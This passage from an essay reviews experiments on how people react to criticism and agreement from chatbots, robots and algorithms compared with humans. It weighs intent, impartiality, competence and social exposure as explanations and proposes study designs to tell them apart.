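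Rathje and colleagues tested the value of information more directly. In their third experiment, with 1,183 people, some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's view, while others only validated it or disagreed. One-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, but validation made the conversation enjoyable. Learning therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason people enjoy chatbots that agree with them. But enjoyment is different from trust, and people may still see a chatbot as competent when they dislike talking to it.

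A chatbot that agrees with users can also lose their trust if it compliments them too much. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that began with a balanced view. It then either adopted the participant's opinion or remained balanced, in either a complimentary or a neutral manner. Adopting the participant's opinion made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust, but it made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust.

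When a chatbot paid compliments, users trusted it more if it withheld agreement, which is the opposite of derogation. Similarly, in the style experiment, friendliness lowered ratings of the agreeing reply. The trust result also limits how far the 1990s experiments on flattering computers apply to chatbots, since a user may enjoy a compliment until the chatbot changes its position to match theirs. Sun and Wang think that several friendly signals together make people suspect a motive.

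However, Sun and Wang's balanced chatbot was a mild critic that gave arguments on both sides and never told users they were wrong. The researchers left out a hostile version because developers train commercial models to avoid hostility. They also didn't include a human conversation partner for comparison, and a person who praises everything we say and abandons their own opinion to agree with us can seem insincere too.

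## Why criticism from a machine may be received differently

People might react differently to a machine's criticism for four reasons. The first is intent, since a human critic may be malicious or self-interested, while software has nothing to gain. People usually see fewer motives in a machine than in a person, although Sun and Wang think users distrusted their friendliest chatbot because they suspected one. The second is impartiality, as a human critic may have favourites, while software supposedly applies one standard to everyone. The third is competence. Software may understand less about the work or the person, which gives people a reason to dismiss its criticism. The fourth is social exposure, because failing in front of a machine may be less embarrassing.

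The competence explanation predicts that people derogate a machine more than a person for the same criticism, while the other three explanations predict that they derogate the machine less. If these opposing effects cancel out, an experiment can find no difference in how much people derogate machines and humans.

### Intent

People who don't suspect a machine of ill will should resent it less for bad news and be less grateful to it for good news. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, report that customers react this way to offers. When an offer was worse than expected, people were more willing to buy and more satisfied if an AI had made it than if a person had. One of their examples of such an offer is an Uber ride home that costs three times as much as the ride out. When an offer was better than expected, people reacted more favourably if it came from a person.

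*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) tried to reproduce published marketing experiments with simulated participants, and it lists some of the original results. The effect of an offer coming from an AI rather than a person depended significantly on whether the offer was good or bad, both in an experiment with 698 people on how likely they were to accept it (p = 0.001) and in one with 400 people on how satisfied they were (p = 0.002). Averaged over good and bad offers, the source made almost no difference (p = 0.8 and p = 0.87), so the AI's advantage with bad offers must have roughly matched its disadvantage with good ones, as the intent explanation predicts. The difference between AI and human sources came mostly from bad news in Choi and Chao's experiments, but mostly from good news in Yalcin and colleagues' experiments.

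However, a high price isn't criticism, and people can accept an offer without thinking well of whoever made it. They may also assume that a price set by software reflects the market and can't be negotiated.

Garvey and colleagues also found that people reacted more favourably to a good offer from a humanlike AI than from a machinelike one, because they thought the humanlike AI had stronger intentions. By the same logic, people should resent criticism more when it comes from a humanlike machine.

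Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *When your boss is a robot*, tested this with 179 students at an Asian university. A robot supervisor gave each student a football quiz and a passing game, and said after each that the student had done very badly. Some students had a robot called Paul, with an animated face and an American accent, while others had one called Robot 17,541, with a blank screen and a mechanical voice. The students could then turn a knob to divert power from the robot. The highest setting, 7, would supposedly put it into something like a coma.

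In this study, the robot's human features had practically no effect on how far students turned the knob (r = 0.01), though Hein and colleagues cite it as showing that people retaliate more against a humanlike robot, and the same claim appears in its subtitle. The claim rests on an indirect effect. Students who met Paul thought robots had more agency, meaning the ability to think and act with intention. Students who saw more agency in robots were more likely to call the criticism abusive, and those who called it abusive turned the knob further. This indirect effect added an estimated 0.08 points to retaliation on a seven-point scale.

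If the chain is real, something else about the humanlike robot must have offset it. Students may have been more forgiving of that robot, as an article by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology suggests that people forgive service robots' mistakes more readily when the robots seem human, because they think such robots have feelings. But the students who met Paul were no more likely to think their robot had feelings. The chain may also not be causal, since people who believe that robots can think may be more willing to call a robot rude.

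In a second experiment, 164 students watched the robot criticize their partner instead. They turned the knob almost as far as the students it had criticized (3.55 against 3.86), and rated the criticism as more abusive (5.65 against 4.84), so wounded pride seems to explain little of the retaliation. Some students may have turned the knob out of curiosity rather than to retaliate, but there is no way to tell how many without a comparison robot that gave praise or said nothing.

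The best test of intent is a pilot study that Yam and colleagues report in a footnote. They showed 296 people videos of a man, a humanlike robot or a plain robot criticizing their performance.

| Critic | Perceived agency (1–7) | Perceived abuse (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 5.67 | 4.37 |
| Humanlike robot | 4.29 | 4.13 |
| Plain robot | 3.08 | 3.68 |

People rated the plain robot 0.69 points less abusive than the man, but giving the robot human features removed about two-thirds of that difference, and the humanlike robot's ratings didn't differ significantly from the man's. This would be expected if criticism seems more abusive when people see intent behind it, but students who met the robot in person didn't find it any more abusive when it had human features. The agency scale also included items on whether robots can communicate, think, plan and remember, which a machine could do without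 wishing anyone harm.

### Impartiality

Intent and impartiality are different explanations, because a critic can be free of malice and still be biased, as when software copies the prejudices of the managers whose decisions it learned from. The two explanations are easy to confuse. In an interview with the Detroit television station WXYZ, for example, Garvey called AI "impartial" and then said that it lacks humanlike intentions.

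The two explanations make different predictions about praise. Praise from a machine should please people less if they think the machine has no intentions, but should mean more if they think the machine is impartial, because the praise can't be favouritism. Puntoni, discussing his research with Yalcin and colleagues in MediaPost, says approval from an objective algorithm ought to be better evidence that a customer deserves it, but customers reacted more positively to approval from a person. The impartiality explanation is consistent with this result only if people don't think about bias until they get bad news, as Choi and Chao believe.

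Choi and Chao's test of impartiality is still the most direct. They reminded people that AI can be biased, which seemed to reduce the AI's advantage after bad news, but the reduction could have been due to chance.

The hint of derogation in Aharoni and Fridlund's mock job interviews also counts against impartiality as an explanation. Accepted students rated the computer's objectivity slightly above the supposed person's (4.50 against 4.10 out of 7), but rejected students rated it well below the person's (3.00 against 4.33).

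Treating everyone alike can also be a fault. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*) invited Greek teachers to comment at the end of a grading experiment. Three in four of the comments that expressed reservations were about AI's inability to consider individual circumstances. One teacher asked whether an AI could know that a student had missed lessons because of illness. That student could dismiss a machine's bad mark because the machine treats everyone alike, which is also why it seems impartial.

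### Competence

People can also dismiss a machine's criticism because they think the machine is bad at the job. If so, criticism should lower their opinion of a machine more when they have read that it isn't very capable.

Han, Cui and Yasseri tested this in two preregistered experiments (*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, 2026). In the first, 1,157 people played a cooperative online game in which they had to identify a robber. They believed an AI manager would choose the best player for a £0.50 bonus, but the choice was random. Before learning the result, they read a description of the manager. One version described a strong problem-solver who argued for its ideas and took the initiative. The other described a manager who sometimes struggled with complex problems, gave in to opposition and preferred guidance.

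Participants who weren't chosen rated the capable AI manager higher on all six measures, including fairness, trust and competence (p ≤ 0.01 for each). Those who were chosen rated it significantly higher only on leadership (p = 0.043). Han and colleagues conclude that people react less negatively to bad news when an AI manager is described as competent, and more negatively when it is described as less competent.

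That conclusion goes further than the evidence. When they analysed all the participants together, they found no significant interaction between the description and the result, so the description may have mattered about as much after good news as after bad. About 780 participants weren't chosen and only about 380 were, which made an effect easier to detect after bad news. Every manager also had a description of its abilities, so it is hard to tell whether one description softened reactions or another sharpened them. The result mattered much more than the description, accounting for about 5% to 8% of the variation in ratings, compared with at most 1.4% for the description.

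The descriptions also concerned assertiveness as much as ability, and neither mentioned judging players. A timid manager can still be good at noticing who solved the puzzle. Every manager was an AI, so people might react the same way to human managers with these descriptions.

In the second experiment, participants saw computer-generated faces designed to look more or less competent, and apparent competence had less influence on their ratings. Han and colleagues suggest that a face weakens the effect of information about competence. But these participants had no written description, and a face may just convey a manager's competence poorly.

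In Wang and colleagues' experiments in China, criticism on subjective tasks was less motivating from an AI than from a person, but the AI's criticism didn't seem any less accurate. This is only weak support for the idea that people respond differently to criticism from machines because of how competent they think machines are.

### Social exposure

Criticism is embarrassing partly because someone else knows about the failure. If a machine's opinion doesn't affect a person's standing, people should worry less about its judgement beforehand and have less reason to derogate it afterwards. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) found evidence that people were more willing to have their behaviour tracked when technology did it without human involvement, because they were less concerned about being judged. But accepting tracking is different from receiving criticism, so this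 finding doesn't show that people derogate machines less for criticizing them.

Students interviewed by Aharoni and Fridlund made more effort when told that the interviewer was a person than when told that it was a computer. They filled silences in 47% of their answers to the supposed person and 28% of their answers to the computer, even though many doubted that the person was real. On a scale from 0 (disbelief) to 1 (belief), their belief in what they were told averaged 0.35 for the person and 0.90 for the computer.

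Their reactions to the verdict fit the explanation less well. If low exposure makes people derogate a critic less, the gap between accepted and rejected students' ratings should have been narrower for the computer than for the person. Instead, the gap in likeability was 1.80 points for the computer and 0.63 for the person, and the gap in a combined measure of expertise was 1.30 for the computer and 0.42 for the person. With so few students, though, these differences weren't significant.

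Having little to lose could even make people more willing to retaliate. Yam and colleagues compare their students' average knob settings of 3.86 and 3.55 with field studies in which employees with abusive human supervisors rated their own retaliation at only 1.80 and 1.57 on a seven-point scale. The two measures are very different, but the employees also risked losing their jobs if they took revenge, while the students risked nothing by turning a knob.

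Criticism from a machine isn't always private, either. The robot in the first of those experiments criticized students in front of a partner and told the partner to make up for the students' poor performance. A student who didn't care about the robot's opinion could still have been humiliated.

### Deferring to a machine

People may also accept criticism from a machine because they defer to machines in general. In the grading experiment by Goulas and colleagues, 1,339 teachers reviewed an obviously wrong mark on a student's work. The teachers had no pride to protect because the work was not their own.

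Each teacher saw an exercise with five answers and a list of the correct ones. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an algorithm. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so it deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own marks.

In the harsh version, the teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.38 points when the 5 came from a colleague and 1.58 when it came from an algorithm. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.30 points (p = 0.003) and describe the error as 22% larger with the algorithm, compared with about 14% without the adjustment. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of 0.30 points.

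People sometimes defer to a machine's harsh verdict even when it isn't about them. If employees accept criticism more readily from an AI than from a manager, some may be deferring to it in the same way, not necessarily because its criticism hurts less.

Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of the effect in the harsh version to the algorithm seeming more able. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that, on average, the teachers rated the algorithm less able than the colleague in both versions. The teachers also rated ability after giving their marks, so they may have been justifying those marks.

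Humanities teachers deferred to the harsh algorithm by about 0.53 points, while science and mathematics teachers showed little sign of deferring. If people dismiss machines' judgments of subjective work, the humanities teachers should have deferred less than the others. Comparisons between subgroups are less certain than the main result, but this one does not support the competence explanation.

### Telling the explanations apart

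Most of these experiments changed several things at once. A name and a face may make a robot seem more capable of malice, but they may also change how accurate it seems. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes an experiment by Sidney Scott-Sharoni in which people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they thought the AI was, the less they changed their answers. People might therefore derogate a humanlike critic because they doubt its accuracy, even if they don't suspect its motives.

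An experimenter could separate these explanations by making some critics more humanlike while telling everyone that the critic agrees with expert judges 90% of the time. People who fully believe that figure have no reason to revise their view of the critic's accuracy after one unfavorable verdict, so simple updating predicts no derogation gap. If the gap is wider for the humanlike critic, intent is the more likely explanation. Since people may not believe the figure, the experimenter would also need to measure their prior trust.

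Other changes would test the remaining explanations, as long as each condition includes both praise and criticism.

| Change | Explanation tested | Predicted effect on the derogation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Make the machine more humanlike, with the same stated accuracy | Intent | Wider |
| Hide participants' names from a human critic | Impartiality | Narrower for the person |
| Raise the machine's stated accuracy from 60% to 90% | Competence | Narrower for the machine |
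| Say that a manager will read the machine's verdict | Social exposure | Wider for the machine |

In the pilot study by Yam and colleagues, people rated the humanlike robot 0.45 points more abusive than the plain one, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. If people found praise from either robot equally harmless, the interaction would also be 0.45 points. An experimenter would need about 260 people in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

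Including observers, as Sinclair and Kunda did, would also help. If the gap is as wide for observers as for the people the machine judges, a general dislike of harsh critics is a more likely explanation than self-protection.
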